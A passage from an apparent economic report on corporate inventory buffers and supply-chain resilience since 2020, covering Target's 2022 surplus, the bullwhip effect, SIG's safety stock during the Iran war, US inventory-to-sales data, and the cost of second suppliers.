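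Target did not reach that margin. Its margin was 1.2% in the second quarter, 3.9% in the third and 3.7% in the fourth. Weak demand may explain the later figures better than the old stock does, since Target had months to clear that stock by then.

### Precaution or a bad forecast

Target did not say in June how much of the surplus it had ordered as a precaution against late shipping and how much it had expected to sell, so the shares can't be reliably estimated. The details suggest, though, that a failed forecast was the main reason for the discounts. On its May earnings call, Target had reported that sales in several categories were weaker than it had expected, according to Fox Business' *Target warns profits will take short-term hit*. In June it still expected strong sales of food, household essentials and beauty products, but it planned more cautiously for goods such as home furnishings,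 where trends had changed rapidly since the start of the year.

If Target had built up the surplus purely as a precaution, it would have had extra stock of goods that people were still buying. It could have ordered less for a few weeks and sold the extra at full price. Instead, it canceled orders and cut prices, which retailers do when they have the wrong goods.

Some of the 43% increase probably had causes other than precaution or error. Shortages had kept many retailers' stocks low in the spring of 2021, which makes the increase from that year look larger. Inflation raised the value of the same number of goods. Slow shipping also adds to inventory, even if no one decides to hold more, because a retailer that takes ownership at a foreign port counts goods at sea as its own. If such a retailer normally has 60 days of stock and imports half of what it sells, a voyage that takes 30 days longer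 adds 15 days of stock, an increase of 25%, all of it at sea.

Ordering early as a precaution can also make forecasting errors larger. A buyer who usually orders three months ahead would choose May's lamps in February. One who adds two months in case the ships are late would choose them in December, before the change in demand that Target described had begun. The early order protects against an empty shelf, but it relies on an older guess about what people will want. Precaution may have added to some of Target's forecasting errors in this way without appearing anywhere as safety stock.

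Retailers had good commercial reasons to order early in 2021, when ships were queuing off Los Angeles and empty shelves meant lost sales. Target was trying to sell more, and there is no sign that it accepted a lower expected profit for safety. Its bad year is therefore weak evidence about whether firms will give up efficiency voluntarily. A firm might still hesitate to build its next buffer after such a year, because extra stock held against shortages leaves it more exposed if demand falls.

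### The bullwhip effect

Small changes in what shoppers buy can cause large swings in orders to factories. Economists and planners call this the bullwhip effect, because a flick of the wrist grows as it travels along a whip. It can happen even if everyone in the chain follows a sensible rule.

Suppose a retailer and its wholesaler each aim to hold four weeks of stock. Each treats the latest week's orders as its forecast, and deliveries arrive before the next week begins. Shoppers have been buying 100 units a week and now buy 110. The retailer orders 110 to replace what it sold and another 40 to raise its stock from 400 to 440. The wholesaler receives this order for 150 and assumes that demand has grown by half. It orders 350 from the factory, 150 to replace what it ships and 200 to raise its stock from 400 to 600.

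| Week | Shoppers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 150 | 350 |
| 2 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

A lasting 10% rise in sales has led to a factory order three and a half times the usual size, followed by a week with no order. In general, if a firm holds k weeks of stock and its demand rises by x units, its next order rises by (1 + k)x. If k is four, each stage multiplies the change by five.

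Precaution makes this much worse. Suppose deliveries have become unreliable, so in week 1 the retailer also decides to hold six weeks of stock. It now wants 660 units and orders 370. The wholesaler still holds four weeks of stock, but it cannot tell whether the retailer is making a one-time purchase for a buffer or seeing a surge in sales, so it orders 1,450 units and then nothing for nine weeks. If the wholesaler could see the retailer's sales, it would avoid most of this, which is one reason Toyota gives its suppliers a firm production plan months ahead.

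Wadhwa (2026), in *When Protection Hurts*, lists four causes that researchers have identified. Firms read too much into recent orders, as in the example. They also order in batches, buy more when prices are low, and inflate their orders when a supplier is rationing. A buyer who needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it asks for will order 200. When the supplier catches up, all 200 arrive. There is also a psychological cause. In laboratory experiments with the "beer game", in which players run the stages of a beer supply chain, people order more than they should, especially just after a shock.

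Wadhwa also models the point at which a firm's protective measures cost it more than the disruption itself would have. The total loss is:

L(R) = D·e^(−μR) + θR²

- D is the loss from the disruption if the firm does nothing.
- R is the strength of its response, such as extra stock and rushed shipments.
- μ is how well the response works.
- θ sets what the response costs. The cost grows with the square of R because hoarding and rushed orders cause congestion.

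With D = 10, θ = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the best response is about 3.8, which cuts the total loss from 10 to about 2.9. A response of 10 prevents almost all of the original damage but costs 10, so doing nothing would have been slightly better. In this model, a firm never responds that strongly if it weighs both costs, but it may go well past that point if it simply responds in proportion to the size of the shock.

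These results depend on the shape Wadhwa gives the cost curve. He proposes ways to fit the model to real data but has not yet estimated how often firms overreact. His extension to many firms is more informative. If each unit of protective ordering prompts other firms to order half a unit more, and they prompt others in turn, the total settles at twice the original amount. If it prompts a full unit or more, the total grows without limit. A firm deciding how much to order has little reason to consider the shortages it causes for others, so a buffer that benefits one company can leave the whole chain worse off.

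Target's cancellations then swung orders in the other direction. Suppliers that had increased production because Target and its competitors were ordering early lost orders they had counted on, although shoppers had not cut their spending by nearly as much.

### SIG's safety stock

SIG makes cartons that keep milk and juice for months without refrigeration, and it needs a steady supply of polymers and aluminum to make them. The Iran war raised the prices of both materials and of freight. About a quarter of all oil shipped by sea in 2025, some 20 million barrels a day, went through the Strait of Hormuz, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026). Most polymers are made from oil or gas, so SIG had reason to worry.

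On the July 28 earnings call, Ann-Kristin Erkens, then SIG's finance chief, told analysts that the company had "intentionally built some safety stocks in response to supply chain uncertainties". Occhino puts the rise in inventory over the first half of 2026 at about €80m, but the balance sheet in SIG's *Interim Report 2026* (2026) shows a rise of €72m, or just under 20%, from €369.5m in December to €441.6m in June.

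Perhaps only a small part of the increase in SIG's inventory was unusual. SIG spent only €54.0m in cash on additional inventory. Most of the other €18m of the increase probably came from exchange rates, because the euro weakened over those months and stock held in countries such as Brazil and China became worth more in euros. SIG had also put €47.5m into inventory in the first half of 2025, before the war. Its carton sales peak in the fourth quarter, when customers buy extra to earn their annual rebates, so its stock is naturally low in December and rises afterwards. If 2025 was a normal year, SIG spent only €6.5m more than usual on stock in 2026, and higher material prices could account for some of that.

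The deliberate part may still have been larger than €6.5m. SIG might have built more stock than it needed in 2025, or it might have needed less in 2026 because business was slow. But most of the €80m was probably not a response to the war.

SIG's free cash flow, the cash left after investment and lease payments, was negative €32.2m. Without the spending on inventory, it would have been positive by about €22m. Even with that spending, it improved from negative €139.8m a year earlier, which *Strong execution drives solid financial performance* (SIG, 2026) attributes to lower payments to customers under incentive programs, lower investment and lower taxes.

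SIG's adjusted operating margin also rose, from 14.8% to 15.6%. In the second quarter, SIG had introduced surcharges to cover the higher cost of the polymers and aluminum whose prices it had not fixed in advance. Mikko Keto, then chief executive, told analysts that the surcharges had offset the increase. But they explain little of the better margin. Adjusted operating profit rose by €10.7m, of which €10.1m came from lower depreciation, largely because SIG had written down assets in 2025. Profit before depreciation was almost unchanged, at €372.6m against €372.0m, so the higher margin is not evidence that the safety stock had paid for itself.

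### The analysts' question

Analysts asked Erkens whether the extra stock was permanent. She said it depended on how volatile markets remained, and that SIG could reduce the stock by the end of the year or keep it at the same level.

A rough calculation suggests why she wouldn't commit. SIG's gross profit in the half-year was about 36% of its cost of sales, so if a shortage stops production, each €100 of extra stock saves about €36 of gross profit. Holding that stock costs €20 a year at the carrying cost used earlier for Toyota. The stock therefore breaks even if the chance of needing all of it is about 56% a year. If SIG holds it for only six months, the cost falls to €10, and the stock breaks even if the chance of needing all of it in those months is 28%.

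This is a high bar, and the true one is probably lower, because wages and rent continue when a factory stops and some customers may not come back. A small reserve of one scarce polymer can also protect the sale of the whole carton, just as a cheap chip protects the sale of a car. Stock bought before a price rise saves money even if nothing runs short. Still, general stock of this kind looks worthwhile in a war and hard to justify in quiet times. Erkens's answer fits a company that is self-insuring and will reconsider as the risk changes. She did not suggest that SIG would keep the stock if it no longer expected a financial benefit.

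It is also unclear what investors thought of the extra stock. SIG's shares closed 8.4% higher on the day of the results, at 15.33 francs, according to Moneycab's *SIG sieht sich nach operativ starkem Halbjahr auf Kurs* (2026), and had not been above 15 francs for about a year. The results clearly beat the forecasts of analysts polled by AWP, a Swiss financial news agency, especially on margin. Investing.com, whose transcript of the call Occhino links to, instead reported that SIG had missed estimates and its shares had fallen, possibly because it used different forecasts and an earlier price. Either way, investors were reacting to profit, sales and the outlook all at once, and a few million euros of safety stock was a small part of the news.

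The same is true of SIG's next results. On October 27, SIG reported a strong third quarter and raised its margin targets for the year and the medium term, according to *SIG erhöht Jahres- und Mittelfristziel* (2026). The target range for 2026 rose from 15.7–16.2% to 16.0–16.5%. SIG's shares jumped again, which BFM Bourse's *SIG flambe après avoir relevé sa prévision de marge* attributes to the higher forecast and talk of a dividend, which SIG had not paid for 2025. Erkens, who had said the extra stock could go either way, became chief executive in August and now decides what happens to it.

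### Who paid, and how easily each could stop

Both companies could see a threat to their supplies. SIG was buying during a war that had already raised its costs, and retailers in 2021 could see ships waiting outside the ports. Target failed to foresee that shoppers would want different things. Demand for SIG's products was steadier, since milk consumption doesn't depend on fashion, and its revenue at constant exchange rates grew by 0.8% in the half-year.

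Other companies had learned about this risk at the start of the pandemic. According to Fox Business' *Companies grapple with post-pandemic inventories dilemma*, carmakers and luxury brands had stock they could not use when demand collapsed in 2020, and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev had to share the cost of undrunk beer with its distributors.

Target's shareholders paid for most of its surplus through lower profits, and its suppliers paid for some of it through cancelled orders. Shoppers got discounts on furniture and clothes, though Target was raising other prices. SIG's customers paid surcharges for materials and freight, but there is no sign that they paid separately for its safety stock. SIG bore that cost itself, and it was small. It borrowed at 4.0% in April, and at that rate even the full €72m increase would cost less than €3m a year in interest, before storage and other carrying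 costs.

SIG can also reduce its stock without a clearance sale. The increase equals about 6% of what it spent making and delivering its products in the half-year. If the extra stock is mainly materials that go into most of its cartons, SIG can return to its earlier level by buying that much less than it uses for six months. Target could not clear its unwanted lamps this way.

A buffer that is easy to use up or sell is less risky to build, but it is also easy to abandon. Strabag, an Austrian construction company, hoarded so much steel and lumber in the pandemic that rivals accused it of buying up everything. Holding the steel carried little risk, since it keeps well and a builder will always need more. Strabag's chief executive, Thomas Birtel, still planned to run down the hoard as soon as deliveries returned to normal, because "our margins are so, so narrow". The drugmaker Incyte had more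 than doubled its stock of finished products, partly as a precaution, but expected to return to pre-pandemic levels within a year because medicines expire. BaSt-Ing, a German seller of forestry equipment, had increased its stock of some parts from one or two months' supply to six and had not decided whether to keep the larger stock.

SIG's full-year results will show whether it has made the same choice as Strabag. Its inventory will probably fall by December whatever it decides, because customers stock up in the fourth quarter, so it is better to compare the year-end figure with the €369.5m it held the previous December, after adjusting for exchange rates and polymer and aluminum prices.

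## How much stock firms have held since 2020

American businesses held about as much stock relative to their sales in early 2024 as at the end of 2019, and they have held less since then. The shortages of 2021 had depleted their stock, so much of the restocking in 2022 that looked like new caution only restored earlier levels. Importers built up stock again in early 2025 to get ahead of tariffs, but that increase had disappeared by the end of the year.

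Economy-wide inventory totals can show whether firms in general moved away from just-in-time, as many said they would, but they can't show a stockpile as specific as Toyota's.

### The American figures

The inventories-to-sales ratio is the stock that firms hold at the end of a month divided by that month's sales. A ratio of 1.32 means that firms hold enough stock for 1.32 months of sales, or about 40 days. The seasonally adjusted figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales, March 2026* (2026).

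| | Ratio, March 2025 | Ratio, March 2026 | Change in stock | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 1.57 | 1.51 | +1.3% | +5.5% |
| Wholesalers | 1.30 | 1.21 | +2.9% | +10.9% |
| Retailers | 1.29 | 1.26 | +1.9% | +4.4% |
| All three | 1.38 | 1.32 | +2.0% | +7.1% |

All three groups held more stock than a year earlier, but their sales grew faster. To keep the ratio of stock to sales at 1.38, they would have needed about $135bn more stock than the $2.71 trillion they had.

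The decline began well before 2025. YCharts' *US Business Inventory/Sales Ratio*, which reposts the Census figures, shows a total ratio of 1.42 in the spring of 2023, 1.40 in November 2024 and 1.37 in November 2025. The ratio for manufacturers fell from 1.61 in April 2023 to 1.56 in October 2025, according to YCharts' *US Manufacturers Inventory/Sales Ratio*. Both tables match the Census release for March 2025, so it is reasonable to read them together. By May 2026 the total ratio had fallen to 1.28, according to *Total Business*, a series on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Over three years, American businesses reduced their stock relative to sales by a little over four days' worth.

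The Census Bureau then revised the figures, using historical corrections and its annual business surveys for 2023 and 2024. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Advance Economic Indicators Report, August 2026* (2026) lists new retail estimates published on September 28, 2026, and new wholesale estimates scheduled for October 26. The total inventory-to-sales ratio for September 2025 was revised from 1.37 to 1.42. The latest ratio, for September 2026, is 1.33, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* (2026). The revised data therefore show a fall of 0.09 over the year, while a comparison with the old 2025 figure would show a fall of only 0.04.

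Mixing unrevised and revised figures can even reverse the apparent direction of a change. Wholesalers' stock grew by 0.7% in September 2026 and their sales by 2.8%, so the ratio of stock to sales must have fallen. But Morningstar's *U.S. Wholesalers' Inventories Rose at Slower Pace in August* (2026) gives an unrevised ratio of 1.18 for August, and Morningstar's *U.S. Wholesalers' Inventories Rose in September* (2026) gives a revised ratio of 1.21 for September, so comparing the two wrongly suggests a rise. The revised ratio for September 2025 was 1.34.

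In *Increasing Inventories*, a paper on the long-run trend, Carreras-Valle (2024) reports that the average American business ended 2019 with about a month and 12 days of sales in stock, a ratio of roughly 1.4. In July 2024, before later revisions, FRED showed a ratio of 1.37 for each month from February to May. Carreras-Valle rounds to the day and may have used slightly older data, but the two figures are close enough that a large general increase since 2019 is unlikely.

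Stock had been much lower in between. The ratio rose from 1.27 in October 2021, where the YCharts table begins, to 1.39 in December 2022. This rise, nearly four days of sales in 14 months, came from wholesalers and retailers and does not show a move to larger buffers. The wholesale ratio went from 1.23 in October 2021, according to YCharts' *US Wholesalers Inventory/Sales Ratio*, to 1.31 the following August, when the retail ratio reached its highest level since February 2021, according to Haver Analytics' *U.S. Business Inventories Continue to Rise*. Target and Walmart had too much furniture and clothing in these months. The ratio for manufacturers, who had suffered most from missing parts, was 1.49 in both October 2021 and December 2022, and it stayed between 1.45 and 1.50 from September 2021 to March 2023.

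The manufacturing series appears to jump from 1.48 in March 2023 to 1.61 in April. American factories are very unlikely to have added four days of stock in a single month. The table almost certainly joins old figures to revised ones at that point, so the ratios for 2021 and 2022 are too low to compare with those for later years.

### Changes that are not decisions

The ratio of stock to sales can change a lot without any firm changing how much stock it wants, most quickly when sales change. Before seasonal adjustment, the total ratio fell from 1.47 in February 2026 to 1.27 in March because sales rose by 17% while stock rose by only 1%. Seasonal adjustment removes regular swings like this one but cannot remove the effects of a recession or a rush of buying. Car dealers' ratio rose from 1.80 in March 2025 to 1.88 a year later, and lower sales accounted for about two fifths of the increase.

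Rising prices can lower the ratio of stock to sales even when firms hold the same amount of stock, because firms generally value stock at what they paid for it and sales at what customers pay now. Suppose a shop holds 1,400 units that cost $8 each and sells 1,000 a month at $10. Its ratio of stock to monthly sales is 11,200 ÷ 10,000, or 1.12. If it raises the price to $11, the ratio falls to 1.02 with the same 1,400 units on the shelves. If its costs have also risen by 10%, the ratio returns to 1.12 once the shop has replaced the old stock.

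The mix of products has a similar effect, because some goods sell much faster than others. In March 2026, food shops held about three weeks of sales and clothing shops more than two months. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Wholesale Inventories Edge Higher as Sales Jump in September* reports that the wholesale ratio fell from 1.36 to 1.33 as petroleum sales rose by 9.2%. The ratio for durable goods, such as machinery, held steady at 1.83, while the ratio for nondurable goods, which include petroleum, fell to 0.92. These average to 1.33 if durable goods make up 45% of sales. If their share dropped to 40%, the total would fall to 1.28 even if every wholesaler held as many weeks of each product as before.

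Higher oil prices during the Iran war probably lowered the ratio of stock to sales in 2026, because they increased the dollar value of sales and gave more weight to goods that firms sell quickly. Wholesalers, who handle much of the country's fuel, had both the largest growth in sales and the largest fall in the ratio. Sales by all businesses were 12.5% higher in September than a year earlier, too large a rise to come mostly from higher quantities. Firms may therefore have run down their buffers by less than the low ratio suggests. But the value of their stock rose only 5.1% over the same year, and because prices were rising, the quantity probably rose by less.

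General merchandise stores, the category that includes Target and Walmart, were still holding down their stock four years after the 2022 glut. In March 2026 they held 2.0% less stock than a year earlier, even before adjusting for inflation, while selling 2.8% more.

### A rise that began in 2005

Carreras-Valle found that stock was already rising before the pandemic, so comparing levels before and after it does not isolate the pandemic's effect. American manufacturers' stock fell relative to sales for about 25 years, reaching a low of one month and four days of sales in December 2005. By the end of 2019, it was 12 days higher. The increase appears in every broad manufacturing industry, and in materials and half-finished goods as well as finished products. Wholesalers' and retailers' stock also began rising relative to sales in about 2010.

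Her explanation is that manufacturers were buying more of their inputs from far away. Foreign inputs rose from 13.3% of the total in 1997 to 16.5% in 2018, and China accounted for most of the increase. Nearly 80% of imports from China come by sea, which takes about a month, often longer. Industries that use more foreign inputs also hold more stock. A 10% increase in foreign inputs goes with about 7% more stock of materials and half-finished goods.

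Carreras-Valle built a model to test whether this could explain the whole trend. In the model, a firm chooses between domestic inputs and cheaper foreign ones. Only part of each order arrives in the period when the firm places it, and the rest arrives in the next. The share that arrives on time varies at random and tends to be smaller for foreign orders. Demand also changes between periods, so a firm that waits longer for its inputs needs to keep more of them in stock. She then added two historical changes to the model. Better transport and information technology shortened domestic delivery times, which reduced stock, and rising productivity in China made foreign inputs cheaper, which increased it.

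With both changes, the model reproduces half of the decline in inventories before 2005 and 81% of the rise afterward. The 81% depends on the model's assumptions about delivery times and how firms respond to them. Still, Carreras-Valle did not fit the model to the path of inventories, so the resemblance is evidence for her account.

Before the pandemic, manufacturers' stocks grew by 12 days of sales in 14 years, or a little under a day a year. If that pace had continued, manufacturers would have held about four more days of sales by the end of 2024. An analyst who found such an increase might credit it to the lessons of 2021 even if firms had learned nothing from that year. The earlier pace might not have continued, though, because it depended on a shift toward Chinese suppliers that could not go on forever.

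In the model, firms hold more stock because distant suppliers are cheap but unreliable, and the saving on price more than covers the cost of the extra inventory. The Minneapolis Fed's *Death to inventories! (Long live inventories.)* likewise describes manufacturers as choosing to hold stock as insurance against long and erratic shipping rather than find steadier suppliers. The largest and longest increase in American manufacturing inventories in recent decades was therefore probably self-insurance, and it happened while firms were still praising just-in-time.

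### Japanese importers

A better way to isolate the pandemic's effect is to compare firms that the disruptions hit harder with similar firms that they hit less. *Global Sourcing and Firm Inventory During the Pandemic* (Zhang and Doan, 2024) makes this comparison for Japan, where just-in-time began. It uses a quarterly government survey of about 6,000 manufacturers, from the start of 2015 to the middle of 2021, matched to a second survey that records which firms buy from abroad. It counts a firm as an importer if the firm had imported in at least two of the five years before the pandemic, as about a quarter of the sample had.

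Their main estimate comes from an equation that can be written in simplified form as:

Stock ÷ quarterly sales = a × importer + b × (importer × pandemic) + controls

- "Importer" is 1 for importing firms and 0 for others.
- "Pandemic" is 1 from the first quarter of 2020 and 0 before it.
- The controls account for a firm's size and for anything that affected all firms in its industry or its prefecture in a given quarter.

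Zhang and Doan found that before the pandemic, importers held more stock than other firms, by about 11 percentage points of quarterly sales, or ten days of sales. The gap then widened by 5.33 points, or almost five days. The average firm in the sample held stock worth 57% of a quarter's sales, so the increase was about 9% of a typical firm's stock.

Some of the increase was probably unsold goods. Finished products account for 2.39 points of it, and they accumulate when customers stop buying. When Zhang and Doan measured the stock itself instead of dividing it by sales, importers' finished goods showed no significant increase, but materials and half-finished goods still did. Those two categories account for about 2.6 points, or a little over two days of sales, which is a more realistic upper estimate of the deliberate buffer.

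Shipping delays may explain part of what remains. Zhang and Doan argue that their controls account for these delays, since they varied by industry and region. But delays at sea affect importers more than firms in the same industry that buy at home, and the estimate measures the difference between these two groups. A firm that places larger orders because they take longer to arrive may only be keeping the same protection as before. Zhang and Doan acknowledge that they do not try to separate deliberate changes from unintended ones.

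Among Japanese parent companies with factories in China, those whose Chinese factories cut exports to Japan more sharply in early 2020 held more stock over the following year, mainly in half-finished goods. The relationship was the opposite for companies with factories elsewhere. This fits the idea that firms respond to disruptions they have experienced themselves. However, the comparison is between different companies after the shock, and those most dependent on Chinese parts may already have held more stock before it.

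The importers' extra stock peaked in the second quarter of 2020, declined for the rest of that year and rose again in early 2021. The data stop soon afterwards, so the study covers only six quarters of the pandemic, all before the worst of the chip shortage had passed. Zhang and Doan call the increase persistent but acknowledge how early their data end. In *From just-in-time to just-in-case*, a short summary of the research, they write that it is premature to conclude that manufacturers have completely left just-in-time.

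### Days of stock in company accounts

Company accounts give a more favorable picture. In a sample of American companies that the accounting and consulting firm KPMG follows, days inventory outstanding (stock divided by yearly cost of sales, times 365) rose from 73 in 2020 to 80 in 2024. A company with a yearly cost of sales of $1bn would have increased its stock from $200m to about $219m. At a carrying cost of 20%, holding the extra $19m costs almost $4m a year.

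An increase of seven days over four years is substantial, and changes in profit margins do not distort it because the measure uses cost on both sides of the ratio. But sales collapsed in spring 2020 and stocks ran low in many industries later that year, so some of the increase could be a return to normal. The earlier trend could also explain some of it, since at the pace Carreras-Valle measured for manufacturers before the pandemic, stocks would grow by more than three days in four years. The sample also covers only particular companies, while the Census Bureau estimates the total for all businesses, and large companies may have behaved differently from small ones.

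Consultants often call stock like this "excess", usually meaning that a company holds more than the leanest firms in its industry. They also sell advice on reducing it. Their figures for the amount of stock may be accurate, but calling it excess assumes that there is no good reason to hold it. Until a shortage occurred, a firm that deliberately kept four months' supply of a critical chip would look worse on this test than a competitor that had none.

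### Surveys and the tariffs of 2025

Managers' plans for their buffers have changed quickly. In McKinsey's yearly survey of supply chain executives, 46% of respondents in 2024 expected to cut their buffers and 7% expected to add to them. In 2025, 45% of respondents whose companies the tariffs had affected were adding stock. The two questions went to different groups, so the answers do not measure a change in the same firms. But they suggest that few executives regarded the buffers of 2021 and 2022 as permanent, and that many were ready to build new ones as soon as they had a reason.

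The stock they built shows up in a broader measure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the ratio of private inventories to final sales, which exclude most sales from one business to another. FRED's *Ratios of private inventories to final sales of domestic business* puts the ratio at 2.26 in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.32 in the first quarter of 2025, when importers were rushing to bring goods in before the tariffs. Over the next three quarters it fell to 2.25, 2.24 and then 2.20, below its level before the rush.

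Part of the peak came from how sales are measured. Final sales of domestic business exclude imports, so a surge in imports can lower measured sales while raising inventories. The Census ratio hardly changed, from 1.39 in December 2024 to 1.38 in March 2025, because sales rose as well. Car dealers sold more in March 2025 than in March 2026, though total retail sales grew by 4.4% over that year. Many of their customers were probably also trying to buy before the tariffs took effect.

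Buying ahead of a tariff can save money even if no shipment is ever lost. Suppose an importer expects a 25% duty on a product that costs $100. Bringing it in three months early costs $5, at a carrying cost of 20% a year, and saves $25. The importer has no reason to rebuild the extra stock after selling it, because later shipments will incur the duty anyway. By 2026, with the tariffs in force, many importers made the same calculation and put off their holiday orders. In both years they chose the cheaper option, and any protection from disruptions was a side effect.

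The surge also shows that firms can add stock quickly when the benefit is clear. Nobody had to persuade importers to rent the space or find the money. When a firm goes years without building a buffer, as most carmakers did with simple chips, the practical difficulty of holding more stock seldom fully explains why.

### Stockpiling in 2026

In August 2026, 81% of respondents to a survey by BSI, the British standards organization, were stockpiling or about to start. Some companies, including SIG, had already built some safety stock because of the Iran war. If most firms were doing the same on a large scale, total inventories should have started to rise.

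American stocks grew that summer. Wholesalers' stocks rose by 1.3% in July and retailers' by 0.8%, according to the Census Bureau's August report, and imports of goods rose by $17.4bn in August. But much of this came just before the holiday season, after importers had delayed their orders, and higher prices raised the value of their purchases. Sales grew faster than stocks in September, and the total ratio of stocks to sales fell from 1.35 to 1.33.

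If firms holding 81% of all stock had each increased it by 10%, the total would have risen by about 8% before any change in prices. The actual rise over the year to September was 5.1%, including price changes. BSI's respondents may not resemble American businesses as a whole, and some had not yet begun stockpiling. Still, either the typical stockpile was small or most of it did not exist yet. Such a survey counts a firm that buys an extra week's supply of one polymer the same as one that doubles everything in its warehouse.

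### Which buffers lasted

The extra stock that firms have kept longest is what they need to buy from distant suppliers. Manufacturers held stock worth 1.51 months of sales in March 2026, up from about 1.13 months at the 2005 low. Carreras-Valle leaves out petroleum refiners, who hold little stock relative to their sales, so the true increase is probably larger. Most of the increase came before the pandemic, and it will probably last as long as firms buy from distant suppliers.

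Retailers and wholesalers added stock in 2022 partly to replenish their inventories and partly by mistake, and general merchandise stores have continued to trim theirs. The stock that firms built up because of tariffs in 2025 lasted less than a year. Japanese importers kept a modest buffer for at least six quarters, but the data don't show whether they still held it after shipping returned to normal. The strongest sign of a lasting change is the extra week of stock in KPMG's sample, though the earlier trend and the low starting point may explain much of it.

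American manufacturers' ratio of stock to sales has fallen by 0.10 since the spring of 2023. If they had added just one week of sales to their stock, the ratio would have risen by 0.23 and they would now be holding about $146bn more, at a cost of some $29bn a year, assuming a carrying cost of 20%. A general retreat from just-in-time would therefore be easy to see. Prices explain some of the fall, but there is no sign of firms across the economy paying for a large buffer year after year, whether for profit or for safety.

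A targeted buffer could easily be too small to notice in national inventory figures. Carmakers worldwide use about $35bn of chips a year, so a four-month reserve for all of them would be worth just under $12bn. If American manufacturers held all of it, their stock would rise by little more than 1% and their inventory-to-sales ratio would go from 1.51 to about 1.53. The Census Bureau has revised its figures by more than that. Firms may also have protected themselves in ways that add nothing to inventory, such as approving a second supplier.

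## Second suppliers and relocated production

Firms may have become safer after 2020 by adding suppliers, even though they hold less stock relative to sales. Many have changed where they buy. China's share of American imports fell from 21% in 2017 to about 9% in 2025, and India now assembles about a quarter of the world's iPhones. But a firm gains a backup only if it keeps its old source as well as the new one, and trade figures cannot show whether it did. Studies that follow individual firms can partly show this, and they found that firms had added few suppliers up to 2020.

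### What a second source costs

Before a second supplier can deliver, the firm has to test and approve that supplier's version of the part, which can take up to a year for some car chips. The supplier also needs its own tools, such as the steel mold for a plastic housing, which fits only that part and cannot be used in two factories at once. The firm loses some of its volume discount when it splits the order. It then has to keep buying from both suppliers, because a supplier without orders will give the production line to another customer and move its trained workers to other jobs.

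Suppose a firm buys a million housings a year from one supplier at $5 each, then gives 30% of the order to a second supplier. If the smaller orders raise the average price by 2%, the firm pays $100,000 more a year. A second mold that costs $500,000 and lasts five years adds $100,000 a year, and $150,000 of testing, spread over the same period, adds $30,000. The second supplier therefore costs the firm an extra $230,000 a year, or 4.6% of what it spends on the part. Unlike surplus stock, a mold and a test report have almost no resale value once the danger passes.

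Under Toyota's parallel sourcing, different suppliers make the same part for different makes of car. This should avoid some of this cost because each supplier has a large order of its own.

Firms that diversified their suppliers paid systematically higher prices for their inputs, according to work by Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues cited in *Supply Chain Resilience* (Khanna, Morales and Pandalai-Nayar, 2022). Having two suppliers can also lower prices, since neither can charge too much without losing business to the other. Some of the firms that paid more may have been buying better goods, but the savings from competition don't usually seem to cover the cost of a backup supplier.

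### When both suppliers fail

Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Adding a second supplier therefore reduces the chance of a complete stoppage by 4.75 percentage points. At $230,000 a year, the second supplier pays for itself if a stoppage would cost the firm more than about $4.8m.

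The protection is weaker if both suppliers buy their plastic from the same chemical plant. In that case:

Chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × q²

- c is the chance that the shared plant fails and stops both suppliers.
- q is the chance that a supplier fails for reasons of its own.

The table keeps each supplier's total risk at 5% and changes only how much of it comes from the shared plant.

| Chance that the shared plant fails | Chance that both suppliers fail | Stoppage cost at which the backup breaks even |
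|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | $4.8m |
| 1% | 1.2% | $6.0m |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | $9.4m |
| 4.9% | 4.9% | $230m |

If both suppliers depend on a plant that fails once in a century, a complete stoppage is nearly five times as likely, but the second supplier is still worth having if a stoppage would cost $6m. When almost all the risk comes from the shared plant, the firm pays $230,000 a year for a second supplier that reduces its risk by a tenth of a percentage point. In 2011 Toyota could not name many of its suppliers' suppliers, and a firm in that position can believe it is self-insuring when it is buying almost no protection.

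The calculation also assumes that either supplier could fill the whole order. In the example, the second supplier would have to more than triple its output to replace the first. If neither supplier can expand, the firm loses an average of 5% of its parts a year, the same as with one supplier, though the losses are smaller and come about twice as often. A useful backup therefore needs spare capacity as well as approval, and both cost money.

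Moving production costs less than adding a second supplier. A firm that moves its whole order from a Chinese supplier to a Vietnamese one pays for the mold and the tests but keeps its volume discount, so in the example it spends $130,000 a year instead of $230,000. It still depends on a single source, though, and if the new supplier is as likely to fail as the old one, the chance of a stoppage remains 5%. The firm may have other good reasons to move, such as avoiding a tariff on Chinese goods.

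### What firms did with their supplier lists

The best evidence that American companies add suppliers comes from what their executives tell investors. In *Supply Chain Risk*, Ersahin, Giannetti and Huang (2022) analyzed about 200,000 earnings-call transcripts from 8,000 companies listed in the United States between 2002 and 2020. They measured how much supply risk each company perceived by counting how often phrases about supply chains came within ten words of "risk", "uncertainty" or a synonym. They then compared this measure with the company's known suppliers a year later.

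When a company's perceived risk rose from the median to the 95th percentile, its number of suppliers rose by 3.6%. Most of the new suppliers were in the United States, and the company generally kept its existing suppliers on other continents. Companies that perceived more risk also tended to choose large suppliers and to acquire more companies in industries that supplied them or bought from them.

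Executives might talk about supply risk to justify changes they had already planned. To check this, Ersahin and colleagues used only the part of a company's perceived risk that they could predict from its suppliers' earnings calls. They still found an increase in the number of suppliers.

The increase was small, however. The average company in the data had eight known suppliers, so a 3.6% increase is about 0.3 of a supplier. Even if every new supplier was a backup for an existing part, only about one company in three or four would have gained one after a very large rise in perceived risk. Many of the new suppliers may have made something else. The data come from public sources such as company filings, which miss many small suppliers and don't show whether two suppliers make the same part.

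Companies added suppliers when executives sounded uncertain about the future, but not when they only described supply chain problems. A self-insuring firm would behave this way, because a past loss matters to it only if it makes another one seem more likely. Subsidies are unlikely to explain a pattern that spans 19 years and many industries, though tariffs were one source of the uncertainty after 2018.

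Indian firms responded differently to an actual disruption. Khanna and colleagues used tax records of daily sales between firms in a large Indian state from April 2018 to October 2020. India locked down the whole country in March 2020 and classed each district as red, orange or green, with the strictest rules in red districts. The researchers could therefore compare firms in the same industry and district whose suppliers happened to be in different zones.

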